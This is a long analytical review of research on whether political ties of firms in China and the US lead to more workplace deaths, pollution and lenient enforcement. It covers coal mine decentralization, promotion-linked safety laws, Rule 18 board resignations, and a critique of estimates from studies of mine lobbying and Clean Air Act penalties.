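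The departures also bias the comparison of each firm with itself, because a firm is more likely to lose its connection after an accident. Suppose that connections have no effect on safety, and that each of 1,000 connected firms has a 20 percent chance of a fatal accident every year. At the departure rates above, 111 of the 200 firms with an accident would lose their connection, as would 288 of the 800 without one. Of these 399 firms, 28 percent would have had an accident in their last connected year, but only 20 percent would have one the year after. A researcher who studied only firms that changed status would wrongly conclude that a connection made an accident 1.4 times as likely.

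In the actual data, the chance of at least one death was about 1.5 times as high in connected years, which is uncomfortably close to 1.4. The gaps in death rates and severe accidents are considerably larger, so this problem probably can't explain them fully, but it may have inflated them. The comparison across all firms is useful here because it doesn't depend on which firms changed status, and it gives a similar gap. The Fisman and Wang draft also reports separate results for firms that hired a connected manager, where accidents had less influence on the timing. The share of these 36 firms with at least one death rose by 42 percentage points in the year the manager arrived. Among 25 firms that lost a connected manager, the share fell by 32 points in the year after the departure, but this is harder to interpret because an accident may have caused the departure.

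### Other explanations for the gap

Fisman and Wang say they had no random variation in political ties, so they could not prove that connections cause deaths. They tried instead to rule out other explanations.

The results for severe accidents, which are harder to hide, are the best evidence that connected firms are actually more dangerous, rather than more honest about deaths or more closely watched by journalists and regulators. Company and official records of these accidents mostly agreed, and newspapers never reported one that the official records had missed. The gap between connected and unconnected firms was also smallest in coal mining, where remote sites make deaths easiest to conceal. This suggests that hidden deaths, if they affect the gap at all, make it look too small. That seems right to the extent that connected firms are better at hiding deaths, which is more plausible than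 their being more honest.

Connected firms might also have more deaths because former officials are bad managers. Fisman and Wang argue that incompetent managers should produce low profits, while connected firms earned more. But a manager can run a profitable firm and know very little about mine ventilation, so the profits are stronger evidence against general incompetence than against ignorance of safety. Adjusting for managers' age and experience in the industry made little difference. Connected firms also received fewer pollution fines, which makes it less likely that their managers were simply reckless, since reckless managers should be fined more.

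The most serious alternative explanation is selection, in which a firm about to take on more dangerous work hires a former official to deal with the authorities if something goes wrong. Fisman and Wang argue that such a firm should suffer less after an accident, but connected firms suffered more. This is decent evidence that firms didn't hire officials to manage the aftermath, but weaker evidence that they didn't hire them to get plants approved. In their 2013 draft, firms that gained or lost a connection were increasing their workforce about twice as fast as the average firm, so some were probably opening new sites. Adjusting for sales and investment only partly accounts for this, because two firms can spend the same amount on expansion and take very different risks.

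Former officials might also push output at the expense of safety because they hope to return to government. If so, connected firms should have grown faster in sales and employment. Among firms that gained or lost a connection, Fisman and Wang found no link between being connected and either measure, although profits were higher. Even if this explanation were right, connections would still be causing deaths, but stricter inspectors might prevent fewer of them.

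A new manager could make a company more dangerous within a year. Fisman and Wang cite research showing that new chief executives often change a firm's finances and operations quickly. Safety spending is also a large cost that a manager can cut in a single budget, though the consequences may take longer to appear.

Fisman and Wang also matched each connected firm-year with unconnected ones of similar size, profit, investment and industry. They call the result comparable to their regressions, but their appendix gives a gap of 0.29 to 0.34 deaths per 1,000, six or seven times the regression estimate. The appendix figures may come from an earlier version of the data, before they capped extreme values, but either way this check adds little. The estimates barely changed when they allowed each industry its own trend over time, which is more reassuring.

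It's also unclear how far a connection's influence reaches. Fisman and Wang placed each company in the province of its head office, and companies based in Beijing account for 410 of the 1,332 deaths. Many of these workers probably died in other provinces. A former vice-mayor may have a lot of influence over inspectors in his home city, but it's less clear why an inspector several hundred miles away would fear him. If connections work only locally, including deaths at distant sites would make their effect look smaller. If the gap is just as large at distant sites, something other than frightened local inspectors must explain it. The published results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

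### Whether the kind of tie matters

Fisman and Wang had too few former provincial and national officials in their sample to compare them with former mayors. *Not All Political Ties Are the Same* (Li, Cuypers and colleagues, 2025), a study of pollution, suggests that the difference could be important. It used a government-run survey of 6,758 privately owned Chinese firms from 2008 to 2014. It counted a firm as connected if its owner was a delegate to the People's Congress or to the official advisory body that sits alongside it, both of which exist at every level from the township to the nation.

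Firms whose owners held a provincial or national seat polluted less than others by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much firms typically differ from each other), while firms whose owners held a seat at city level or below polluted about a quarter of a standard deviation more. Li and colleagues attribute this to the different priorities of each level of government. The national government had made the environment a priority and expected prominent delegates to set an example, whereas city officials put growth first and so had reason to want their delegates' factories to produce more. Consistent with this, local ties were associated with more pollution where the city had set a higher growth target.

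Li and colleagues estimated pollution from the levy that each firm paid, which depends on emissions that the firm declares and local officials check. In a separate set of 12,952 industrial firms, levies and recorded emissions had a correlation of 0.60, so the levy is a reasonable but rough guide. It is more trustworthy for firms with local ties, because they looked dirtier even though any undercharging by officials would have made them look cleaner. Firms with national ties looked cleaner, which could mean that they polluted less or that officials did not dare to bill them in full. The survey was anonymous and didn't follow firms over time, so Li and colleagues could not compare a firm before and after its owner won a seat.

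This helps interpret the deaths, because Li and colleagues place former mayors and vice-mayors in the lower tier of government. Hiring a former minister may not have the same effect as hiring a former vice-mayor. But the two studies also measure different ties. A delegate still has a position to lose and may feel obliged to please the government, while a former mayor mostly brings old contacts. Nobody seems to have compared death rates across both kinds of tie and both levels of government.

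### Replications and later evidence

Fisman and Wang's article has about 210 citations in Scopus, but no replication or direct rebuttal seems to have appeared by 2026. Many of the economics papers that cite it study political connections and pollution, fraud or corporate investment, and a few study workplace deaths from other angles. Judging by their titles, none rebuilds the firm-level data or extends it past 2013. The lack of replication is a weakness because the main result depends on 129 connected firm-years that two researchers classified, and their own estimate halved between drafts.

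Officially recorded workplace deaths in China have also fallen since then, from more than 83,000 in 2009 to just over 18,000 in 2025, according to *Corporate whistleblower system and workplace safety performance*. Part of the fall comes from a change in the statistics. China Labour Bulletin's *Work safety* reports that the government stopped counting what it calls "non-production accidents", and that its exact method remains unclear. A gap of 0.05 deaths per 1,000 workers was large in 2010, but we can't assume it is still the same size.

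Later evidence on Chinese coal mines points in the same direction. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-corruption, safety compliance and coal mine deaths*, found that death rates fell more in provinces that felt the national anti-corruption campaign more strongly. Their data are for provinces, so they can't be used to tell whether connected mines improved the most. Still, the campaign helps separate cause from selection because Beijing ordered it and individual firms did not choose when it arrived. The "No safety, no promotion" laws help in the same way, because they changed what a local official stood to lose from a death without changing who managed the mine.

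## Chinese reforms that changed officials' incentives or cut firms' ties

Chinese authorities have introduced "No safety, no promotion" laws, moved coal mine inspections between Beijing and the provinces, and ordered officials off company boards. Researchers have used each of these changes to test whether ties between firms and officials make work more dangerous or punishment less likely. Because firms did not choose the reforms, this is better evidence than a simple comparison of firms with and without ties, but other things were changing at the same time.

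### Coal mines under provincial control

Until 1998 China's Ministry of Coal Industry managed the country's 94 "key" state coal mines, which still produced 48 percent of its coal in 2003. The mines were losing money, and in March 1998 the central government handed them to the provinces in the hope of making them profitable. Each province then inspected the mines for safety and also collected their taxes, which gave it a financial reason to keep them producing. In February 2001 the central government created a national agency for coal mine safety and took the inspections back, but the provinces kept managing the mines.

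Jia and Nie argue in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017) that provincial control made it easier for regulators and mines to collude. Their earlier draft, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011), sets out the model and estimates in detail.

In the model, a mine can use a safe method or a cheaper, dangerous one. To use the dangerous one it has to bribe the local government. Because the dangerous method is cheaper, the mine also produces more coal, and the local government keeps a share *s* of the tax on it. A government with a bigger share gains more from the extra coal, so it can accept a smaller bribe. If the tax rate is *t*, the bribe it asks for, as a share of the mine's after-tax revenue, is

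k = (1 − t − st) / (2(1 − t))

With a tax rate of 20 percent, a local government that keeps none of the tax asks for half of the mine's after-tax revenue, and one that keeps all the tax asks for 37.5 percent. The amounts aren't realistic, but they illustrate how letting provinces keep the taxes makes collusion cheaper for the mine, and therefore more likely.

Jia and Nie tested this with data on deaths per million tons of coal at the key state mines in 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. The rate averaged 2.45 over the whole period, and it was higher by 1.0 to 1.3, or about half the average, in the three years of provincial control.

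The evidence for this rise is fairly weak. The reform reached every province at once, leaving no unreformed province for comparison, and most of the estimates are only just distinguishable from chance. The 1998 handover moved the inspections but also put the mines under new managers who were supposed to make money. The change in 2001 is a cleaner test, since only the inspections changed hands. But in Jia and Nie's separate estimates for 1998 to 2005, the death rate was only 0.7 to 0.9 higher under provincial control, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

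The comparison between provinces is more convincing. In each province one vice-governor is responsible for industrial safety, and Jia and Nie traced the careers of all 71 people who held this job. About 43 percent came from the province they governed. A native is more likely to know the mine managers, or to know someone who does, so a secret deal should be easier to make. Under provincial control, the death rate was about 4 per million tons higher in provinces with a native safety vice-governor. The average in those years was 3.3.

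Part of that gap comes from Zhejiang's exceptionally high death rate in 1998. The table excludes that observation and shows how the gap between provinces with native and non-native vice-governors changed compared with 1995.

| Year | Who inspected the mines | Extra deaths per million tons under a native vice-governor |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Beijing | −0.7 |
| 1997 | Beijing | 0.4 |
| 1998 | Province | 3.2 |
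| 1999 | Province | 2.0 |
| 2000 | Province | 3.6 |
| 2001 | Beijing | 0.0 |
| 2002 | Beijing | 0.1 |
| 2003 | Beijing | 1.5 |
| 2004 | Beijing | 0.3 |
| 2005 | Beijing | 0.8 |

The gap appears in the first year of provincial control and vanishes in the year Beijing took the inspections back. Each yearly figure has a margin of error of a little over 2 either way, so 1999 is borderline, but the pattern is hard to explain without collusion. If natives ran worse safety departments, there should be a gap in the other years too. If Beijing had appointed natives in the most dangerous provinces, the gap should have existed before 1998. Natives might be better at hiding deaths or care more about local miners, but either would make the gap look smaller than it really was. The gap was also about as large when Jia and Nie compared the same vice-governor in different years.

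A native vice-governor under provincial control meant about 27 more deaths per province each year, close to the average of 31, but no clear increase in the number of accidents. Accidents may have become deadlier, or the result may only reflect gaps in the accident records, which are missing for more than a quarter of the observations.

Jia and Nie also found lower death rates where newspapers had a larger circulation, which they interpret as the press making collusion riskier. I wouldn't rely much on this result, which they call very preliminary. The estimate implies that a typical difference in circulation would cut deaths by 3 per million tons, more than the average death rate. It is also no longer statistically significant once the regression includes a separate trend for each province.

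The results are evidence that a regulator's personal ties to a place can matter even when the mines have hired nobody with political connections, as long as the regulator's own government profits from the coal. They don't compare connected firms with unconnected ones, because all of these mines belonged to the state.

### Promotions that depended on deaths

In 2004 Beijing began giving each province a "death ceiling", a maximum number of accidental deaths for the year, which the province divided among its cities. Some provinces then passed "No safety, no promotion" laws, which tied local officials' careers to these targets. Guangdong passed the first in 2005, and 20 of the 31 provinces had one by mid-2014. Qinghai also passed safety rules in 2005, but they specified no punishment for officials who exceeded their ceilings, so Fisman and Wang counted it as having no such law.

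In provinces that passed a law between 2008 and 2013, the death rate after the law was 86 percent lower at connected firms and 30 percent lower at unconnected ones. Deaths were falling across China in these years, which probably explains much of the 30 percent drop. If the death rate at connected firms would also have fallen by 30 percent without a law, it ended up about 80 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

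The regressions show the same thing. In provinces without a law, connected firms had 0.079 more deaths per 1,000 employees a year than similar unconnected firms. The laws reduced this gap by 0.087, slightly more than its full size. Fisman and Wang found almost no effect on unconnected firms. These results roughly match the audit model's predictions, although in the model connected firms remain somewhat more dangerous.

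Provinces chose whether and when to pass these laws, so the laws are not a true experiment. Provinces where coal mining was a larger part of the economy were more likely to pass one. After accounting for coal, Fisman and Wang found that a province's income, population, worker deaths and corruption cases did not predict whether it passed one.

They also compared connected and unconnected firms in the same province and year, and the results barely changed. This is the most useful check because anything that made a whole province safer, such as richer local governments or better hospitals, would affect both groups. The results could still reflect something that affected connected firms in particular. For example, a provincial leadership might have passed a safety law as part of a wider crackdown on well-connected companies, and the comparison would then attribute the effects of the whole crackdown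 to the law. The sample is also small, so a few bad accidents before the laws could have changed the 86 percent figure considerably.

Pollution fines showed the opposite pattern. In provinces with a law, connected firms were about 15 percentage points less likely than unconnected firms to be fined for pollution in a given year. In provinces without one, the two groups hardly differed. Fisman and Wang suggest that when connections stopped protecting firms from safety inspectors, firms used them to avoid the cost of controlling pollution instead. If so, a reform that covers only one kind of harm may lead firms to cause more of another.

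This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In comparisons of each firm only with itself, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The laws may also have made firms cleaner, since a chemical plant that fixes its valves because of a safety law will probably leak less.

The pattern also weakens the argument that connected firms' managers can't be reckless, which rests on those firms getting fewer pollution fines. Connected firms were fined less often only in provinces with a law, where they no longer had extra deaths. In the provinces where they were more dangerous, regulators fined them for pollution about as often as other firms. The fines are therefore little evidence of why workers at connected firms were dying.

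Under the audit model, the laws could also make connections worthless, but firms kept hiring former officials. The profit estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion, although Fisman and Wang note that connected firms remained more profitable in provinces with a law. They point out that both results make sense if connections still helped firms avoid pollution rules. The results would also make sense if connections had always been valuable mainly for reasons unrelated to safety, in which case we would expect the laws to reduce deaths without making former officials less attractive to hire.

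### Officials leaving company boards

In October 2013 the Communist Party's personnel department issued a document known as Rule 18, which barred serving officials above a certain rank from holding positions in companies. It also barred people who had left office within the previous three years from joining companies in the field they used to supervise. The rule was part of the national anti-corruption campaign and surprised firms. At the time, officials held about 45 percent of independent directorships at companies on China's main stock markets. (Independent directors are outsiders who are supposed to watch managers on behalf of shareholders.) About 300 officials resigned within eight months.

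For researchers, the advantage of Rule 18 is that these firms lost their officials for reasons that had nothing to do with their safety or pollution records. Florackis, Fu and Wang (2023), in *Political connections, environmental violations and punishment*, found that heavily polluting firms that lost officials under the rule became more likely to be punished for breaking environmental rules, and were punished more often. An earlier draft, Wang's *Political Connections, Environmental Violations and Punishment*, describes the method. (This is Jingjing Wang, not Fisman's co-author.)

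Wang collected 816 punishment records for 386 firms from 2012 to 2015, using the same Beijing non-profit that Fisman and Wang relied on for pollution fines. The draft compares 48 firms that lost all their official directors with 49 similar firms that the rule did not affect. Before the rule, punishments followed similar trends in the two groups. Afterwards regulators punished both groups more often, but the increase was larger for firms that lost their officials. There was no similar effect when academics and other non-officials left boards at the same time, so losing a director doesn't seem to explain the increase by itself.

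The effect was larger in provinces with more corruption and less efficient courts, where we would expect connections to matter most. It was also larger at private firms. Wang found no clear effect at state-owned firms, which have other ties to the government.

These subgroups are very small, though. The private-firm comparison includes only 19 firms that lost officials, and its estimated coefficient is 13.9, which would raise a firm's chance of punishment from almost zero to almost certain. Estimates like this usually appear when one of the groups had no punishments in one of the periods, so the direction may be right but the size is not informative. Even the main comparison has only about 80 firm-years with any punishment.

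The extra punishments may have come because inspectors stopped overlooking violations or because the firms started to behave worse. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting to Green or Connecting to Grey*, found some support for the second explanation. Among 379 heavily polluting firms from 2011 to 2018, those that lost officials cut their environmental investment by 0.096 percent of revenue, or about 38 percent of the average of 0.255 percent. They argue that officials on the board had been pushing firms to spend more on the environment because the government had made it a priority. Firms that spend less on cleaning up should be punished more often, even if inspectors had never favoured them.

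But the drop in spending became clear only about two years after the rule took hold, when Wang's data had already ended, so it probably doesn't explain the extra punishments in 2014 and 2015. Lenient inspectors remain the better explanation. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge a 2022 study of private firms, by Xiao and Shen, which found that connections worsened environmental performance. Both findings could be true if officials' influence depends on what the government wants from the firm, as the evidence on local and national delegates also suggested.

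Neither of these studies looked at workplace deaths. An independent director attends a few board meetings a year and doesn't decide how often a mine checks for gas, but a former vice-mayor who becomes deputy chief executive might make that decision. Rule 18 therefore provides good evidence that a tie to an official can affect punishment, but only indirect evidence about accidents.

### How much of the fall in deaths is real

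In 2007 at least 3,598 people died in Chinese coal mines and 34 in American ones, according to Jia and Nie. China mined a little over twice as much coal, so its death rate per ton was nearly 50 times as high. Recorded deaths in Chinese coal mines have since fallen enormously, but it's difficult to credit any single reform because so many came at about the same time. In 2004 Beijing introduced the death ceilings and required coal companies to set money aside for safety, a requirement it extended to other industries in 2006. In 2005 it raised the national safety regulator to the rank of a ministry. Any of these reforms could have saved lives without changing the value of firms' political connections.

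Some of the fall may also reflect underreporting, since an official whose promotion depends on the number of reported deaths can lower it either by preventing deaths or by not reporting them. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found evidence of underreporting under the death ceilings. If officials reported honestly and had no precise control over accidents, provinces should finish the year just above their ceiling about as often as just below it. Instead, there was a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling in every category of accident they examined.

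They interpret this as a sign of manipulation. It probably is, although an official two deaths short of the ceiling in December could also have ordered the mines to stop work until January, which would save lives and produce some of the same pattern. The same study found that accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone designing such a scheme should expect inspectors to both improve safety and manipulate the measures.

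Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, looked for concealment by comparing different kinds of accident, using data on 13,350 accidents between July 2000 and December 2005. After the death cap took effect, reported workplace deaths fell by 33.8 percent and reported accidents by 29.4 percent, relative to what would otherwise have happened. These declines came entirely from sectors where officials could not check each other's reports. In the online appendix, Liu reports no clear change in road deaths, but a fall of about 42 percent in deaths in all other sectors, mostly mining. Road deaths are presumably harder to hide because several authorities may have a record of the same crash.

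This is what we would expect if officials were hiding deaths, but also if they were better at making mines safe than at making lorry drivers careful, since a mine has an owner, a licence and a gate that an inspector can lock. Another of Liu's results is slight evidence against the simplest kind of cheating, which is to report three deaths as two because a third death makes an accident "severe". If officials did this often, accidents with exactly two deaths should have become more common after the cap. There is no sign of that, and the estimates for both two-death and three-death accidents are negative.

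Officials also seem to have responded to one another. In *The Neighborhood Effect in Bureaucracy*, Shi and Xi (2016) found that coal mine deaths in a Chinese city between 2001 and 2011 depended on recent deaths in other cities. Within a province, this effect was as strong between distant cities as between neighbouring ones. Competition for promotion can explain this better than geology can, since officials in the same province are rivals for the same jobs, while cities that share a coal seam are usually close together. However, the effect was short-lived, and the study doesn't show whether officials were copying each other's safety measures or each other's ways of counting deaths.

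The "No safety, no promotion" laws gave officials a stronger reason to hide deaths, and connected firms were probably in the best position to help them do so. In 2001, 81 miners drowned in Nandan County, in southern China, and local officials helped the mine's owner cover it up. Jia and Nie report that the head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years. If the laws led to more collusion like this, reported deaths would fall more at connected firms than at other firms, even if the mines were no safer.

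I think concealment is unlikely to explain most of the 86 percent fall, because most of the death counts in Fisman and Wang's sample come from the firms' own reports, not from local officials. Looking only at severe accidents would be a good check, but their working paper doesn't describe such a test for the laws.

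## Lobbying, campaign money and enforcement in US mines and air pollution

US researchers have had no reform like Rule 18 to study, so they have used elections and committee seats in Congress to separate the effect of political ties from firms' reasons for seeking them. The best of this evidence is about air pollution. Regulators punished firms somewhat less when more of the candidates those firms had funded won close elections, though the firms' pollution apparently didn't change. Shcherbakova's estimate that death rates in mining rose by 40 percent after mine owners lobbied doesn't hold up.

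### Enforcement at mines whose owners lobbied

Shcherbakova tracked US mine owners quarterly from 2000 to 2018, separately for each state where they had mines. The sample excludes Massey Energy, which ran the Upper Big Branch mine where an explosion killed 29 people in 2010, so that disaster can't account for the results.

The table gives two estimates of what happened in the quarter after an owner lobbied on mine safety. The simple one compares those quarters with the same owner's other quarters. The second uses a home-state legislator's seat on the labour committees as an instrument, which is intended to remove selection.

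| Outcome | Simple estimate | Estimate with the instrument | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory inspections | 3% more | 1% fewer | No |
| Total citations | 4% fewer | 33% fewer | No |
| Citations per inspection | No difference | 29% fewer | Barely |
| Proposed fine per citation | 2% lower | 89% higher | No |
| Average cut in contested fines | 4.5 points smaller | 33.7 points larger | Yes |
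| Average cut in uncontested fines | 0.7 points larger | 5.5 points larger | Yes |
| Share of fines that the owner paid | 0.3 points higher | 10.1 points lower | Yes |
| Deaths per million hours worked | 0.003 more | 0.318 more | Yes |

(The last column refers to the estimates with the instrument.)

Shcherbakova combined the significant effects and concluded that an owner who lobbied could expect to pay about $59,900 a quarter for violations, about 30 percent less than the $86,600 expected otherwise. The largest benefit came from contested fines, where the average cut rose from 28 percent to 61 percent. This is surprising, because judges with lifetime posts decide almost all of these cases. The commissioners above them reviewed only 0.2 percent of the violations that owners contested between 2000 and 2015.

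Results that aren't significant don't show that lobbying made no difference. The estimate for mandatory inspections, for example, is compatible with anything from half as many to nearly twice as many. The 30 percent saving leaves out the estimate that lobbying made proposed fines 89 percent higher. With that estimate included, lobbying owners would pay about 31 percent more than they otherwise would. Lobbying probably doesn't raise fines, but the size and even the direction of the total effect depend on which imprecise estimates are included.

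The saving, about $26,700 a quarter, is also small compared with the average of about $320,000 that firms in the sample that lobbied spent on lobbying. But that spending covered about four issues, and a firm with mines in several states might save in each state, so we can't tell whether the lobbying paid for itself.

### Why the death estimate is unreliable

The 40 percent figure apparently comes from a mistake in converting units. Shcherbakova analysed the inverse hyperbolic sine of the death rate, which behaves much like a logarithm for large numbers but leaves numbers close to zero almost unchanged. Death rates in the sample are close to zero, averaging 0.027 per million hours. An increase of 0.318 in the transformed rate therefore means about 0.32 more deaths per million hours, which would make the rate roughly 13 times the average, not 1.4 times.

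The paper instead describes a rise from about one death per million hours to 1.4, the result of treating 0.027 as a logarithm. At one death per million hours, 327,000 miners working 2,000 hours a year would suffer about 650 deaths a year, but fewer than 100 US miners died in any year of the study.

A thirteenfold rise can't be right either. Owners lobbied in about 15 percent of the observations. Even if every death in the sample had come in the quarters after lobbying, the average rate in those quarters would be less than 0.2. Subtracting the estimated effect of 0.318 to get the rate without lobbying would leave a negative number of deaths.

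Some of the other estimates have the same problem. Owners paid about 97 percent of their fines on average, whether or not they had lobbied. If lobbying lowers that share by 10 points, the owners who lobbied would have paid about 108 percent of what they owed without lobbying. For contested fines, lobbying more than doubled the average cut, but it also lowered the share of fines that were reduced at all by 5.3 points, even though that share averaged only 4.8 percent.

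The estimates for less serious harm are just as extreme. They imply that accident rates rise nearly sixfold after lobbying, though this result isn't quite significant. The estimated effect on deaths falls from 0.350 in the second quarter after lobbying to 0.035 in the third, but a mine that had been neglecting its ventilation is unlikely to become safe again in three months.

The underlying problem is that the instrument barely affects lobbying. The 2-point effect of a committee seat has a standard error of about 1 point. Economists usually divide an instrument's effect by its standard error, square the result and want at least 10. Here the figure is between 4 and 8, depending on how Shcherbakova measured firm size, and about 5 in the calculation for deaths. In the calculation behind the 61 percent cut in contested fines, the effect has the wrong sign, meaning that owners with a legislator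 on the committee were slightly less likely to lobby.

A weak instrument normally produces very wide margins of error. Several of these estimates have narrow margins because the method also assumes that the unmeasured influences on lobbying and on the outcome follow a bell curve. When the instrument is weak, the estimates depend mostly on that assumption, which fits deaths poorly because almost every observation is zero and a few are large.

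Shcherbakova also has to assume that legislators leave local mines alone unless an owner lobbies them. But an owner can ask for help by telephone, without hiring a lobbyist or filing a report. A legislator on the labour committee might also press MSHA to be stricter, because miners and union members vote too.

Shcherbakova tested whether mining companies were getting their allies onto the committee. Only 37 of the 421 House members who served on it between 1947 and 1995 had requested it as their first choice, and members from coal states were only slightly more interested in it than others. This is decent evidence against that possibility, although it predates the study period and doesn't cover what members did once they had their seats.

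Another test was whether seats on 15 unrelated committees also made firms more likely to lobby on mine safety. None clearly did, but seats on three (Appropriations, Armed Services and Veterans' Affairs) seemed to make firms less likely to lobby. Chance alone should produce about one such result in 15. The apparent effect of an Appropriations seat was also larger than that of a labour committee seat. This suggests that committee seats are correlated with other differences between states or periods, which the instrument then picks up.

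The conclusions have also changed between versions. In a 2016 conference paper, Shcherbakova used a similar instrument, found no significant difference in penalties, and concluded that lobbying money appeared "not to corrupt U.S. mine regulators". The later version still finds no clear effect on the size of fines, but its conclusion differs because it examines more steps of the enforcement process. The later version doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal.

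The simple estimates are more believable but inconclusive. The estimated death rate was 0.003 per million hours higher after lobbying, but the margin of error runs from a fall of half to a rise of nearly 80 percent. The sample is too small to detect a true increase of 40 percent, or about 0.011 deaths per million hours. Accident and injury rates were about 11 percent lower in the quarters after an owner lobbied. Across the whole sample, lobbying owners had more accidents (2.9 a quarter against 1.9), probably because they ran more and bigger mines.

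### Campaign donations and Clean Air Act penalties

Researchers can study the effects of campaign donations using close elections, which is more reliable than using a weak instrument. In *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, Heitz, Wang and Wang (2023) studied penalties under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states enforce. They counted a firm as connected to a member of Congress if its political action committee had donated to the member's winning campaign. The study covers races from 1980 to 2010 decided by less than five percentage points. It stops in 2010 because donors became harder to trace after *Citizens United*.

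For each two-year election cycle, Heitz and colleagues took the candidates a firm had backed in close races and calculated the share who won. A firm that backed four such candidates, three of whom won, scores 0.75. The average score was 0.57. The researchers related each firm's score to enforcement in the following year, comparing the firm with itself in other years and adjusting for its finances.

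Almost all the firms in this comparison had political connections. Only 9 percent of the donation records that Heitz and colleagues matched to an election came from close races, so a firm whose close-race candidates all lost would usually still have backed winners in safe seats. The design therefore measures the value of a few more connections in Congress to a firm that already has some, which is probably less than the full value of being connected.

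Firms that had backed more winning candidates faced as many EPA investigations as other firms, but received fewer penalties and paid lower fines. Heitz and colleagues calculate that a one-standard-deviation increase in the score (0.32) lowered fines by 4.4 percent. The result is only just statistically significant for total fines but much clearer for federal fines.

The 4.4 percent is a rough figure. Most firms paid no fine in most years, so Heitz and colleagues added one to each amount before taking the logarithm, which makes the percentage depend on the units. It would be different if they had counted fines in thousands of dollars. Comparing the effects with the sample averages avoids this problem. By that measure, a typical difference in the score meant about 8 percent fewer penalties overall and about 19 percent fewer federal ones.

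In one of several checks on this result, Heitz and colleagues found that a firm's penalties and fines rose after a politician it had backed lost office, as we would expect if the tie had been protecting it. They also repeated the analysis for special elections, which fill seats that fall vacant unexpectedly. These usually happen one at a time, so it is clearer which race gave a firm its connection. Firms that had backed the winner had fines about 59 percent lower than firms that had backed the loser, again with no clear difference in investigations. But there were only 27 close special elections in 30 years, and small samples often exaggerate effects, so this is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

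Some connections seemed to matter more than others. Penalties fell further for firms tied to senior politicians, party leaders, or members of the committees that oversee the EPA or decide its budget, and for firms headquartered in the politician's state. The additional reduction was about ten times the average effect for firms that gave a winning candidate the legal maximum of $10,000.

These comparisons support the idea that politicians pressure the agency, but some of them are weaker evidence than they seem. In 97 percent of the observations, a firm had backed at least one winner from the majority party, so the test of majority connections compares these with only the remaining 3 percent. The biggest donors are probably also big polluters with more penalties to avoid, so their penalties would fall by a larger amount even if the EPA reduced every donor's penalties by the same percentage.

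Cleaner plants probably don't explain connected firms' lower penalties. Heitz and colleagues compared readings from the nearest EPA air monitor within two miles of each plant and found no significant difference at the 5 percent level in any of seven pollution measures. Carbon monoxide came closest to a significant difference, and it was higher near connected firms' plants. Connected and unconnected firms also faced equal numbers of investigations, so lenient punishment is the most likely explanation.

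The monitor readings are less convincing as evidence that leniency did no harm. The estimated effect of going from no winners to all winners is a rise in carbon monoxide of roughly 12 percent, with a margin of error from about zero to 27 percent. That could easily be chance, since one of seven measures will often come this close to significance. But the data can't rule out a percentage increase in pollution as large as the percentage fall in penalties. The monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, and much of the carbon monoxide near a plant comes from cars, which makes a real difference in factory emissions harder to detect.

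### Attorneys general, nuclear plants and workplaces

Under the Clean Air Act, the leniency began only after the EPA had opened a case. It may begin earlier when the politician is also the enforcer, as with state attorneys general, the chief law officers of US states, most of whom are directly elected. Wiedemann (2022) compared companies that had donated to narrow winners and narrow losers in attorney general elections. Those that had donated to a winner were 3 to 6 percentage points less likely to be investigated, although this result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Among companies that lost or settled a case, the connected ones paid fines a third to a half as large as the others paid.

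The difference makes sense because an attorney general can decide not to open a case, while a member of Congress can only pressure the EPA, which carries out some of its inspections on a schedule.

Gordon and Hafer found leniency at the earliest step of enforcement, in how closely regulators monitored nuclear plants. Larger donors also complied less, which is closer to evidence of harm than lower fines are because it concerns how the plants behaved. But breaking a rule at a nuclear plant seldom causes an accident, and serious accidents are so rare that comparing 63 plants could not reveal a difference in accident rates. Companies with troublesome plants also have more reason to spend on politics, so poor compliance may have led to the spending.

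Their weaker finding is that companies cut political spending once their problems become public. If mine owners do the same, they will lobby less after a bad accident, and the quarters in which they lobby will look safer than they should. This could explain part of the lower accident rate that Shcherbakova's simple estimates show after lobbying.

Firms also seem to value political ties as protection against workplace enforcement. Islam, Rahman and Vansteenkiste (2023), in *Buying Local Favor?*, used data from 2006 to 2021 on more than 800,000 US workplaces, all belonging to companies with charitable foundations. About 60 percent of these companies had received at least one penalty for an employment or environmental offence. Companies with past violations in a congressional district were more likely to build ties to its representative and to give to charities near their workplaces.

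Islam and colleagues studied companies that unexpectedly lost a political tie in a close election. In districts where the company had past violations, the chance that it donated to local charities rose from 3.1 percent to 9.4 percent. Donations increased within 25 miles of the workplace and fell slightly elsewhere in the district. This suggests the companies wanted the goodwill of workers and neighbours, who might otherwise report them, more than that of the new representative. The pattern appeared for workplace violations but not for environmental ones.

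This is good evidence that companies treat political ties as insurance, but weaker evidence that the ties protect them, because the study examines donations and doesn't report whether connected workplaces had more injuries. Apart from Shcherbakova, nobody seems to have published a comparison of injury or death rates at connected and unconnected US firms as of 2026. A close-election study of mining companies would be a natural next step because MSHA's records cover accidents at individual mines, but perhaps few mining companies donate in enough close races for it to work.

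### Why lenient punishment might not cause more harm

Mine owners who lobbied and polluters with political connections both apparently faced lenient enforcement, but deaths rose among the miners while air pollution did not change. This contrast rests mostly on the mining study's estimate of deaths, which is unreliable. The air pollution study's result on penalties is fairly good, but its result on emissions is imprecise. There are still reasons to expect leniency to be more strongly linked to harm in some settings than in others.

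On the broadest measure in the air pollution study, penalties averaged about $777,000 a year per firm, a figure inflated by a few huge cases. An 8% reduction in that average is about $62,000, while a typical firm in the sample had assets of roughly $2.6 billion. No sensible company would run a dirtier plant for that saving, especially when it couldn't know in advance that its candidates would win. A much larger or more dependable reduction might change that, but the study can't show whether it would.

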